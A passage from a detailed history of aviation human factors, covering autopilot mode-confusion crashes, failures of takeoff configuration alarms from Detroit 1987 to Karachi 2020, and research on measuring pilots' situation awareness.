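To avoid the upset, the crew needed to know that the autopilot was on, that pushing would not disconnect it in this mode, and that switching it off afterwards would not restore the trim. German investigators attributed the event to the crew's handling of the aircraft, a finding French investigators later summarized in comments appended to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the Nagoya crash described below. Before the A310, both pilots had flown only Ilyushin Il-18s, which had crews of at least four.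 The German report found that managing a glass cockpit with two people had put them under excessive pressure, but it made no recommendations.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg, where clouds covered the nearby Vosges mountains. The crew had accepted radar guidance to avoid a delay, but it did not line the aircraft up with the approach track in time. According to the official conclusions in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew's workload peaked suddenly as they corrected their course, prepared the aircraft for landing and began to descend.

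Their conversation indicated that they intended to descend at 3.3 degrees. The A320 had two pairs of autopilot modes for this kind of approach, and one button switched between them. The pilot selected a track over the ground and a flight-path angle in the first pair, and a heading and a vertical speed in the second. The same knob set the flight-path angle and the vertical speed, and the same window displayed them, showing 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A pilot who mistakenly thought the first pair was active could therefore select 3,300 feet per minute while intending 3.3 degrees.

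The descent began at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so the correct vertical speed is:

vertical speed = ground speed in knots × 101.3 × tan(descent angle)

At 137 knots, a 3.3-degree descent angle (tangent about 0.0577) gives a descent rate of about 800 feet per minute, which investigators gave as the normal rate for this approach. The crew descended at 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast.

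| | Intended descent | Actual descent |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Height lost over the first two nautical miles | About 700 feet | 2,380 feet |
| Altitude nine miles from the beacon | About 4,300 feet | 2,620 feet |
| Average angle over those two miles | 3.3 degrees | About 11 degrees |

The altitudes in *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* put the aircraft 1,680 feet too low when it hit the mountain. It would have lost 2,380 feet in 43 seconds at a steady 3,300 feet per minute, compared with almost three minutes at 800 feet per minute. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* places the impact about three miles after the start of the descent instead of two, which would make the aircraft nearly 1,400 feet too low. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

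In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation could not determine the cause of the high descent rate with certainty, although Aviation Safety Network presents the mode mix-up as a fact. The Commission thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two vertical modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely that the control unit had failed. The similarity between 3.3 and 33 is strong circumstantial evidence for the first explanation, but it does not show whether the pilot forgot to change the mode, pressed the button without effect, or knew the mode and entered the number from the approach briefing by mistake.

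If the crew did confuse the modes, then to avoid the error they needed to know which pair was active before setting the target. The annunciator showed which mode was active, and even without knowing the cause, the crew could have recognized the error from the flight instruments, which showed the high rate of descent, the unusually low nose and the increasing airspeed. The commission concluded that the crew's failure to correct the descent was essential to the accident, whatever had started the descent.

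### China Airlines Flight 140

A fatal accident similar to the Interflug event occurred at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994. The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying the final approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he unintentionally pulled the go lever, a small lever under the thrust lever knob that selects go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine why. He may have mistaken it for the autothrottle disconnect button, or caught it while reducing thrust, since both levers move in the same direction.

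The flight director changed to go-around mode and the thrust increased. Thirteen seconds later, somebody engaged both autopilots, which also went into go-around mode. It is not clear from the voice recording who engaged them. The commission thought the crew might have hoped the autopilots would recapture the landing path. The first officer was pushing on the control column throughout, as the captain instructed, and the stabilizer moved in the opposite direction, as it had at Moscow.

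| Seconds after the first officer pulled the go lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the lever |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| 15 | The stabilizer starts moving nose-up from 5.3 degrees |
| 25 | The captain reads go-around mode from the display and orders the first officer to disengage it |
| 32 | The stabilizer reaches its nose-up limit of 12.3 degrees |
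| 40 | The captain says again that the aircraft is in go-around mode |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection function adds thrust |
| 58 | The captain takes over |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust |
| 81 | The nose reaches 52.6 degrees above the horizon |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The annunciator correctly displayed go-around, and the captain read it aloud twice. The crew probably pressed the landing mode button, but that could not cancel go-around. They first had to select both a different lateral mode and a different vertical mode, and the operating manual was unclear about this. If a pilot selected only vertical speed, for example, the label GO AROUND disappeared although part of the go-around function was still active. In that case, a pilot could read the annunciator carefully and still be wrong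 about what was active.

A more direct solution was to disconnect the autopilots and then correct the stabilizer. The first officer disconnected them but reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." Neither pilot seems to have known how far the stabilizer had moved. The first officer had tried the electric trim switch several times, but it did not work while the autopilots were engaged. Pushing on the column could hold the nose down only for a while, because the stabilizer and elevators together had about three times the area of the elevators alone. When the stall protection added thrust, the nose pitched up further because the engines hung below the wings. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

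The commission could only suggest why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. The captain might not have known that the autopilots were on, or might have believed that the first officer had already canceled go-around mode. The captain might also have thought, perhaps from experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot. The A300 allowed pilots to assist the autopilot with the column while it was capturing the landing beams, but doing so in another phase could be dangerous.

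### Disagreement over the A300 autopilot

Airbus already knew that pilots could end up working against the autopilot. After an A300-600 incident in 1985, it designed a change, approved in 1988, that let pilots disconnect the autopilot by applying 15 kilograms of force to the column. The change did not apply in go-around mode or the last part of an automatic landing. Two more upsets followed, at Helsinki in 1989 and at Moscow in 1991. In June 1993, Airbus recommended a modification that made this possible in go-around mode too, above 400 feet.

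Because Airbus had not made the modification mandatory, China Airlines decided to wait to install it until the flight control computers needed repair, and none did before the crash. Flight 140 was well above 400 feet when the conflict began, and the commission believed that the modification would have prevented the aircraft from getting so far out of trim.

An earlier A300-600 design made a sound whenever the stabilizer moved, even with the autopilot on. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, when it sounded too often, and Airbus turned it off completely whenever the autopilot was on. The NTSB noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways when a pilot opposed them, at any altitude and in any mode. It thought such a disconnection or a warning of stabilizer movement would probably have prevented the Nagoya accident.

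The French investigators, whose comments the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission published, gave more weight to basic flying. They argued that pilots learn early in training to disconnect automation they do not understand and to trim away heavy forces on the control column. They objected to calling the system complicated, and pointed out that Airbus had sent airlines several warnings and that the first officer's training had included an exercise on this hazard in 1992. The commission found that exercise marked on the instructor's checklist but could not establish how the first officer had performed. It also found the manual's cautions hard to follow because they presented overpowering the autopilot as a protection against malfunctions but prohibited it in normal operation.

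The French argument covers how the crew could have recovered, but it is weaker as a defense of the design because, in the Moscow event, another trained crew had already fought the same autopilot without realizing it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended better training but thought routine training could only partly prepare pilots for rare situations under stress, so it also asked for a review of the automation's functions, displays and warnings. French investigators did agree that the autopilot should disconnect when a pilot opposed it, and in August 1994 the French authorities made this modification mandatory.

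### Whether automated aircraft were safer

Supporters of automation argued that a few dramatic crashes gave a misleading picture. Airliners designed in the 1980s generally had lower accident rates than older types, and no Boeing 757 crashed in flight during its first 12 years of service. Orlady (1991), in *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World*, argued that automation could be important in increasing safety if designers integrated it properly with the people using it. Wiener complained that many critics outside aviation had ignored automation's benefits, though he also wanted pilots to do more than monitor it.

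The 757's record is good evidence that a highly automated airliner could be very safe. It does not show how much automation contributed, because new aircraft also had better engines and structures, and the airlines that bought them first may have had better training and maintenance. Comparisons between individual types were also uncertain because crashes were rare. The A320 had three fatal crashes from June 1988 to January 1992, but a count of three is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 for the same amount of flying (a 95 percent Poisson interval).

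Researchers also cannot tell from an overall accident rate whether mode confusion was becoming more common. Automation could prevent more crashes than it caused and still cause some that better displays or different autopilot logic would have avoided. Incident reports provided more cases, and NASA researchers telephoned pilots of newer aircraft who had filed them, but the rate of mode confusion could not be calculated from these reports either. According to Learmount, an FAA team formed in response to the accidents acknowledged in its 1996 review that economic pressures discouraged safety changes that lacked a strong link to an accident.

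## Wrong flaps, gear and pressurization settings despite warning systems, 1987 to 2020

While investigators were trying to understand the new autopilots, crews were still crashing because their flaps were in the wrong position. By then airliners had an alarm to warn of this before takeoff, but it did not sound in crashes in 1987, 1988 and 2008. In 2005 a crew mistook a different alarm for this one. In 2020 a crew touched down with the wheels up after several alarms had sounded.

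### Northwest Airlines Flight 255

On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. It lifted off late, rolled from side to side and hit a light pole about 14 seconds later. The crash killed two people on the ground and 154 of the 155 on board; a four-year-old girl survived. With only the slats extended, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 500 feet, according to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport* (1988).

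At Northwest, the first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, and did not have to tell the captain. That evening, controllers had just changed the runway in use, so at the usual moment the first officer was busy listening to a new recorded airport bulletin and checking that the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. Then the captain missed a turn, and the pilots dealt with other things for almost two minutes. By then they were well past the place where the first officer would usually have set the flaps.

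The taxi checklist should have caught the omission, because flaps and slats were its first item. The captain was supposed to call for the checklist but didn't, and the first officer didn't ask about it as he should have. The NTSB pointed out that other checklists had an obvious cue, such as the start of the last engine, but a crew could run this one at any time after the aircraft started moving. Crews usually finished it within a minute or two, so both pilots may have assumed from how far they had taxied that they had already done it. They had completed some of its items, including the trim and the takeoff speeds.

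The flight data, the damaged flap tracks and a broken slat cable all showed that the aircraft's flaps were retracted, but two other Northwest first officers who saw it go by recalled that they were extended. One of the officers remarked that extended flaps were normal, so both may also have remembered what they expected to see.

The takeoff configuration alarm came from a central warning unit with three power supplies. The second supply powered the takeoff alarm and the captain's stall warning, and the third powered the first officer's stall warning. When both stall warnings work, their voices are slightly out of step, which produces an echo. The cockpit recording had no echo, and sound analysis matched the single voice to the first officer's warning. The filaments in the first officer's stall lights had also stretched, as hot filaments do in an impact, but those in the captain's had not.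 The NTSB concluded that the second supply had no power.

The unit's failure light responded only to internal faults. If a power supply received no electricity, the monitoring logic treated its lack of output as normal and left the light off. In its safety analysis, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the light would come on. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the analysis even if it had been correct on this point, because the agency considered the alarm nonessential. Pilots had other ways to check their flaps.

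The NTSB traced the alarm's loss of power to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. It could not determine whether someone had opened the breaker, it had tripped, or it had looked closed without conducting electricity. The first officer had checked the breaker panels in about two seconds. A pilot who rode in the cockpit earlier that evening had heard a voice call "flaps, flaps" after landing, so the alarm had probably been working then. Northwest required crews to test the alarm when they took over an aircraft, but not before every flight.

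The lack of a takeoff alarm probably misled the pilots again after liftoff. The stall warning started at once, and they had heard several reports of wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The NTSB thought they blamed wind shear for the warning, partly because the lack of an alarm had reinforced their belief that the flaps were set. The wind shear procedure left the flaps where they were, whereas the procedure for a stall after takeoff called for setting them to 15 degrees.

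Two weeks after the crash, McDonnell Douglas recommended that crews test the alarm before leaving the gate on every flight. The NTSB reported in May 1988 that every operator of the type had adopted this check. The board asked the FAA to require a failure light that would also come on when input power was lost.

### Delta Air Lines Flight 1141

On August 31, 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 took off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted and crashed beyond the runway. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died. Unlike the Northwest crew, these pilots had gone through the flap check. They stated during the checklists that the flap lever was in position and the indicators were correct, according to *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (CIAIAC, 2011), the Spanish accident investigation commission's report on a later crash.

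The NTSB's 1989 *Safety Recommendation* explained how a pilot can answer the flap question without looking. On the 727, the flaps were usually set to 15 degrees for takeoff, and the slat setting always came with a green light. The right answer was therefore the same on almost every flight, and pilots could recite it from habit. At the public hearing, both the first officer and the second officer described cases in which pilots had answered based on what they expected.

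The alarm probably failed because of a switch that was supposed to close when a pilot advanced one of the throttles. Its contacts were dirty, and the metal tab that operated it was so bent that it could slide past the switch's plunger instead of pressing it. Boeing's maintenance manual limited how far mechanics could bend the tab, but its service bulletin gave no limit. The switch did not close the first two times investigators tried it at the crash site, and later it worked only some of the time.

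Three weeks before the crash, an inspection had found the warning horn weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced the horn, which was the easiest part to reach, and the alarm then worked. The repair shop cleaned the old horn's contacts, and that horn worked too. One successful test is weak evidence that an intermittent fault has gone, and the NTSB believed this one had probably remained in the system.

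After the Detroit crash, the FAA wrote a bulletin telling its inspectors to review how airlines tested the alarm. It approved the bulletin in June 1988, but the office responsible for Delta did not receive it until August 30, the day before the accident. An inspector there mailed it to Delta on September 14.

The NTSB asked for a new study of the 727's alarm, a test before each flight, and manuals that specified which pilot must visually confirm each checklist item. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the board voted 4 to 1 to blame the captain, the first officer and the failed alarm. It also said that Delta and the FAA had contributed.

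### Degani and Wiener's study of checklists

During the Detroit investigation, a professor of management sciences testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. The NTSB asked the FAA to convene specialists to find out whether some ways of presenting a checklist led to better performance. NASA then began to study the subject, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023).

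The main result was Degani and Wiener's field study, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990). They found problems with the physical design of checklists and social reasons why pilots misused or skipped them. They also considered how schedule pressure and airline mergers affected checklist use. The Detroit crew had trained at Republic Airlines before it merged with Northwest, although the NTSB did not blame the merger for the crash. The study ended with design guidelines, and Degani followed it with a 1992 report on the typography of cockpit documents.

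One dispute was over how long checklists should be. An engineer may want a checklist to include every item needed to verify the aircraft's configuration. But the Flight Safety Foundation (1991) explained in its account of the study that a checklist also has to suit the abilities and limits of the people who use it. A longer list covers more errors but gives a hurried crew more items to recite.

Degani and Wiener wrote in *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal paper, that human-factors specialists had neglected checklists even though investigators often cited their misuse. A field study can show how crews actually use a checklist, but researchers would also have to compare designs to learn how many errors a better one would prevent.

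### Spanair Flight 5022

On August 20, 2008, a Spanair MD-82 (also called the DC-9-82) took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, and no alarm sounded. The plane crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. An hour earlier, the crew had taxied out with the flaps correctly set at 11 degrees, but they turned back because a probe that measured the outside air temperature was reading 104 °C.

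The probe had a heater to keep ice off it in flight, but the heater was on while the aircraft was on the ground, when it should have been off. Mechanics found that the airline could fly the aircraft without the heater as long as no icing was forecast, so they cut the heater's power by opening a circuit breaker. The same breaker powered a panel that the autothrottle needed for takeoff. The first officer kept returning to whether the autothrottle would work, and CIAIAC thought this concern may have distracted the first officer from the flaps.

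It was hot, the flight was late, and the captain was impatient to leave. The crew then missed four chances to get the flaps right:

1. After engine start, the first officer should have moved the flap lever. At Spanair this usually happened when the captain asked for flaps, and a colleague said that this captain normally did ask. This time the captain didn't.
2. The last item on the next checklist was flaps and slats. Before the first officer could read it out, the captain interrupted with an instruction to request permission to taxi.
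3. The crew skipped the takeoff briefing, which included the flap setting. They may have thought that the briefing from their first taxi was enough.
4. Just before takeoff, the first officer read out the final items as "eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed." The first "eleven" was the planned flap setting, which was displayed on a panel between the pilots. The second should have come from the flap indicator.

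The flight recorder showed the flaps at zero throughout this second taxi. The indicator received separate signals from each wing, and it is very unlikely that both wrongly showed 11 degrees. The commission concluded that the first officer had not really checked the indicator. The captain was lining the aircraft up with the runway at that moment, so he had to look outside.

When the stall warning sounded after liftoff, the first officer asked whether an engine had failed and the captain asked how to turn off the voice. The aircraft reached only 40 feet. Extending the slats to their middle position would have reduced its stall speed from 160 to 130 knots.

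The fault in the probe heater may have been a sign that the alarm was not working. Both depended on a relay called R2-5, an electrically operated switch that turned the alarm on and the heater off when the aircraft was on the ground, and did the reverse in flight. If the relay had stuck in its flight position, that would explain both the hot probe and the silent alarm, and the mechanics would have removed the symptom without finding the cause. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* reports many earlier cases worldwide in which a heater fault accompanied a failed alarm.

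This explanation is plausible but unproven. The alarm and the heater used separate contacts within the relay, so in principle the heater's contacts could have failed alone. Investigators analyzed the recovered relay three times, but the commission could not reliably establish why the alarm had failed.

A similar aircraft, an MD-83, had taken off from Lanzarote in 2007 with its flaps and slats retracted. CIAIAC did find why the takeoff warning had not sounded on that flight. A circuit breaker for the ground-sensing relays had been open since maintenance the night before, so the warning circuit behaved as if the aircraft were already flying. The aircraft rolled from side to side and at times lost up to 100 feet of altitude, but it stayed in the air.

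| Takeoff | Likely break in the alarm circuit | Why it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit, 1987 | Circuit breaker for the power supply | The failure light did not respond to lost input power |
| Dallas–Fort Worth, 1988 | Throttle switch that worked intermittently | Mechanics replaced the horn, and the alarm passed its next test |
| Lanzarote, 2007 | Open circuit breaker for the ground-sensing relays | The white marking on the open breaker had turned gray |
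| Madrid, 2008 | Unknown, possibly a ground-sensing relay | The crew probably did not test the alarm during the stopover |

Spanair's manual required crews to test the alarm only before the first flight of the day, although McDonnell Douglas had recommended 21 years earlier that crews test it before every flight. Suppose the alarm fails about once in a thousand flight hours, the rate the FAA gave for most cockpit warnings, and an aircraft makes five two-hour flights a day. If the crew tests the alarm only in the morning, the chance that it has failed by the fifth takeoff, eight flight hours later, is roughly 0.8 percent. A test before each flight reduces that chance almost to zero, apart from failures during taxi.

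Spanair began requiring a test before each flight in October 2008, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*. After the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an airworthiness directive. The FAA issued a safety alert in November 2008 and information for operators about checklists in 2010.

### Whether a warning makes pilots rely on it

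The FAA engineer's view that the alarm was nonessential depended on pilots checking their flaps as carefully with an alarm as without one. Some Northwest pilots testified that DC-9-82 crews used the alarm itself as a check. While taxiing, they briefly advanced a throttle, and if they heard no alarm, they took the aircraft to be ready for takeoff. An instructor who checked other pilots' flying recommended the practice. Crews had a sensible reason to start doing this, because a tiny trim error could set off the alarm on the runway and force them to abandon the takeoff.

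Silence can mean either that the settings are right or that the alarm has failed. The NTSB worried that pilots would think they were also testing the alarm. To test it, they have to advance the throttles when they know something is set wrong, for example at the gate with the flaps still up. If the alarm doesn't sound then, it has failed.

There is less evidence that reliance on the alarm caused any of the crashes. The NTSB found no indication that the Detroit crew had neglected their flaps because they expected an alarm to warn them. Interruptions and habit are enough to explain the omissions there and at Madrid, and habit explains the false answers at Dallas. But a pilot who checks carelessly because an alarm exists sounds the same on a voice recording as one who does so out of habit, so investigators could easily have missed such reliance.

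Accident reports are also poor evidence of the alarm's overall effect, because they leave out the flights on which it sounded and the crew stopped in time. The three crashes are a reason to make the alarm more reliable, since each aircraft in effect took off without one. The FAA took the same view in its 1993 guidance to manufacturers.

### Helios Airways Flight 522

Airliners pump air into the cabin so that people can breathe at high altitude. The cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the air in the cabin. On the Boeing 737 that Helios Airways flew from Cyprus towards Athens on August 14, 2005, an intermittent horn sounded if the cabin altitude rose above 10,000 feet. The same horn served as the takeoff configuration alarm.

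On Helios Airways Flight 522, the pressurization selector was in manual instead of automatic, and the cabin did not pressurize. The Greek AAIASB's report, *Helios Airways Flight HCY522 Boeing 737-31S at Grammatiko, Hellas* (2006), listed the crew's failure to recognize the selector's position as a direct cause. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the findings, the crew missed it during the preflight procedure and then on the checklists before engine start and after takeoff.

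The horn sounded five and a half minutes after takeoff, as the aircraft passed 12,000 feet, according to *B733, en-route, northwest of Athens Greece, 2005*. The crew kept climbing, and as they passed 16,000 feet the captain told the airline's operations staff that the takeoff configuration warning was on. The pilots soon lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

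The takeoff alarm is meant to sound only on the ground, so in a climb the horn should have meant cabin altitude. EASA (2009) described the crew as having taken it for a *false* takeoff warning, which is easier to understand than mistaking it for a real one. Pilots who know that the takeoff alarm should not sound in the air, but forget the horn's other meaning, will conclude that the alarm is faulty. The crew also had other signals, including a master caution light and an indication that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. As the climb continued, the lack of oxygen would have made it harder to work out what those signals meant.

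While the investigation was under way, Boeing reminded crews of the difference between the two warnings, according to FlightGlobal's *Similarity of alarm sounds highlighted as Greek accident probe focuses on failure*. The FAA sent operators an alert in 2008, and EASA published its bulletin in 2009. MiGFlug's *Helios 522*, a company blog article, says the FAA later issued an airworthiness directive about the horn's dual purpose. It also says an American pilot had described the same confusion in an anonymous safety report eight months before the accident.

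A Boeing 737 crew in Australia interpreted the horn correctly in flight in July 2018. According to ATSB's *Cabin altitude warning highlights the importance of checklist management* (2019), it sounded as they climbed through 13,500 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the first officer saw that the switches for the air conditioning units, which supply the cabin with air, were off. A checklist had again failed to catch a wrong setting.

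### Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303

On May 22, 2020, a Pakistan International Airlines Airbus A320 approaching Karachi was at about 9,000 feet instead of 3,000 when it was 15 nautical miles from touchdown, according to AviationSource News' *Final Report on PIA A320 Crash in Karachi Released*. The crew lowered the landing gear at 7,221 feet. Controllers twice advised them to break off the approach. The crew continued and raised the gear again at 1,740 feet, according to Aviation Week's *Preliminary Report Questions Crew Actions In Pakistan A320 Accident*.

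The crew still had several ways to discover that the wheels were up. The flight recorders captured warnings for overspeed, ground proximity and landing gear not down, according to AIN's *AAIB Releases Preliminary Report PK8303 A320 Crash* (2020). Controllers cleared the aircraft to land without noticing that its gear was up. It touched down on its engines, and the crew applied reverse thrust and began to brake.

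The pilots' braking suggests that they believed the wheels were on the runway. They had lowered the gear several minutes earlier and may have remembered doing that but not raising it again. The gear warning also came amid other warnings that an excessively fast and steep approach would set off even with the gear down. Neither explanation is certain, because the recorders cannot show how the pilots interpreted what they heard.

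The crew then took off again, intending to make another approach. Scraping along the runway had damaged both engines, which lost their oil and failed. The aircraft crashed in a residential area, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground, according to *A320, vicinity Karachi Pakistan, 2020*.

The crew could have prevented the accident without knowing whether the landing gear was down, because at 500 feet their speed of 220 knots and descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute were reason enough to abandon the landing. AeroInside's *PIA A320 at Karachi on May 22nd 2020, impacted residential area* lists among the primary causes the crew's departures from standard procedures, their disregard of the controllers' instructions, and poor communication between the controllers and the crew.

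## Situation awareness as a theory and a measure, 1988 to the present

Accident investigators and flight instructors often attribute crashes like these to a loss of situation awareness. Fighter pilots used the phrase before psychologists adopted it. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who complained in 1991 that most people used the phrase intuitively and that it still had no accepted definition.

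In 1991 Hartel, Smith and Prince reported that poor situation awareness was the leading cause in a large set of military aviation mishaps. Endsley later judged it a major cause in 88 percent of the airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 that involved human error, and she repeated the figure in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000. Both studies relied on someone deciding after the event that a crew's awareness had been poor, and critics later concentrated on that judgment.

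### Perception, comprehension and projection

Endsley published her definition of situation awareness in 1988 and the full model in 1995. In a largely favorable review, *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2008) credited her with consolidating a decade of earlier research.

The model has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 approached Bangalore in open descent mode with its engines idling. In that cockpit, perception meant reading the airspeed and the labels for idle thrust and open descent. Comprehension meant realizing that the autothrust would not add power in this mode, so raising the nose would cost speed. Projection meant foreseeing that the aircraft would become too slow before it reached the runway, and that the engines would need several seconds to respond. The crew knew which mode they were in, so they apparently failed at comprehension.

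Endsley's list of what pilots need to know also covers terrain, weather, fuel and other aircraft, so mode awareness is only one part of situation awareness. Pilots can't attend to all of this at once. In her model, they choose where to look based on their current goal and their mental model, which is their beliefs about how the system works. A striking signal can also interrupt them and give them a new goal, but the altitude chime on Eastern Flight 401 did not draw the crew's attention away from the nose gear. A wrong mental model leads a pilot both to look in the wrong place and to misinterpret what is there.

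Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows it. In her model, better awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it, because a pilot can understand the situation and still choose badly, or lack that understanding and succeed by luck.

Richard Pew distinguished ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could gather from the information available, and actual awareness is what the operator has. Charles Billings explained why the distinction mattered in a commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). He thought that if experts consistently know less than they could, either the displays present the information badly or training has not taught people to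 find and interpret it. If even a perfect observer would know too little, the designer has left out information the operator needs.

The crew of Flight 401 missed information that their altimeters showed. On Northwest Flight 255, the displays did not show that the takeoff alarm had lost power, so even a perfect observer could not have learned it from them.

### Stopping the simulator to ask questions

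Endsley also developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure awareness. With SAGAT, researchers stop a simulated flight without warning and ask the pilot about it. The timings below come from recommendations in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which reviewed 14 earlier systematic reviews.

1. The researchers analyze the pilot's goals and decisions to work out what the pilot needs to know, and write questions at all three levels.
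2. Participants practice in three to five trials, so that the first freeze does not surprise them.
3. In the real trial, the simulator freezes at a random moment, at least three minutes after the start, and the displays go blank.
4. The participant answers 10 to 15 questions within about two minutes. A pilot might have to name the active vertical mode, say whether the aircraft is above its planned path, and predict where it will level off.
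5. The flight resumes. The researchers freeze it at least once or twice more, three to six minutes apart.
6. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, or with the judgments of experts who had full information. They score each question or level separately instead of adding everything up.

The random timing stops participants from preparing, and the blank displays stop them from looking up the answers. But the blank displays also make the test depend on memory. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) notes that a participant who cannot recall something may still have been aware of it. A pilot who checks the flight mode annunciator whenever the mode matters might have little reason to memorize it.

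In two experiments reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley found that the freezes did not disturb participants' normal behavior. Sarter and Woods raised the subtler problem that a question can act as a cue. A pilot who has just had to name the vertical mode may watch the annunciator more closely for the rest of the flight. Later studies have mostly found no effect of freezes on performance or workload, but whether the freezes change awareness remains an open question.

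### Asking during the flight, or afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. An experimenter, who may be playing a controller, offers a question that the participant can put off until there is time to answer. The researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A pilot who already knows the active mode should answer at once. One who has to look for it takes longer, and one who has lost track of what the automation is doing takes longer still.

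This avoids penalizing pilots for relying on their instruments, but it makes the response times harder to interpret. A slow answer can mean the pilot was busy. Pilots can also postpone questions until a quiet moment, when their awareness may be better than it was a minute earlier. The question itself can alert them to something they had overlooked.

A cheaper approach is to have pilots rate their own awareness after the flight. In the best-known scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was happening. The score is:

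SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

A pilot who gives ratings of 6 for understanding, 4 for demand and 5 for supply scores 7. Demand and supply concern workload, and the understanding rating depends on the pilot's own opinion. If two pilots are equally confident about the mode and one of them is wrong, they get the same score. Self-rating is therefore a particularly poor way to detect mode confusion, since a confused pilot may be quite sure of the wrong mode. Ratings given after the flight also tend to reflect how it went, because people who have done well assume they knew what was going on.

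Observers can rate pilots instead, but they have to infer knowledge from behavior. Eye trackers record where pilots look, not what they understand.

### How the measures compare

Endsley (2021) compared the two question methods in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. One of her tests was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected from theory, such as a difference between two levels of automation.

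| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% across 152 studies; 94% in the 64 that followed the intended procedure | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Main difficulty | Needs a simulation that can stop | Participants can choose when to answer |

The difference between 94 and 64 percent probably exaggerates SAGAT's advantage, because the higher figure leaves out studies that used SAGAT badly. The figure for all 152 studies is a fairer comparison. Both percentages also depend on the expected differences having been real, and they are likely too high if researchers were less willing to publish studies that found no difference.

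Endsley invented SAGAT, and all the evidence supporting its validity that *Measuring Situation Awareness* found came from two of her own reviews. However, those reviews covered more than 200 studies by many researchers, and the 2026 review still recommended SAGAT as the best current practice. Self-ratings came out worse, as most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to probe questions. Endsley concluded that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload.

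There was much less evidence on reliability. One study of nursing students reported Cronbach's alpha values for SAGAT from 0.37 to 0.72. Alpha is close to 1 when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. A low value would be a serious fault in an intelligence test, but it is less worrying here because a pilot can know exactly how much fuel is left and be wrong about the vertical mode. Low values are still a good reason to report the answers to each question separately and to be careful about describing one pilot as having "more" situation awareness than another.

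### Errors in incident reports

In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley applied the three levels to real incidents. They searched NASA's confidential reporting system for reports that mentioned situational awareness, and classified 262 errors. They assigned 76.3 percent to perception, 20.3 percent to comprehension and 3.4 percent to projection. In 35.1 percent of all errors, the largest group, the information was available but nobody had observed it.

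These figures suggest that making information more noticeable would prevent many errors. They are weaker evidence that pilots seldom misunderstand what they see. A pilot who missed a mode change can say so once a controller points out the result, but one who misunderstands a mode may file a report without ever realizing it. Also, if a pilot never read the label, nobody finds out whether the pilot would have understood it. And since Jones and Endsley searched for a phrase, they found only incidents that somebody had already thought of in those terms.

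### Operators outside the control loop

Bainbridge had described the difficulty of taking over a system after only monitoring it. Endsley called this the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", and she and Esin Kiris tested it in an experiment on route finding.

In Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends actions from stored rules. The system's role varied across five conditions: participants decided alone, the system advised them, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they vetoed it, or it decided everything. Then the system failed, and the participants had to continue without it.

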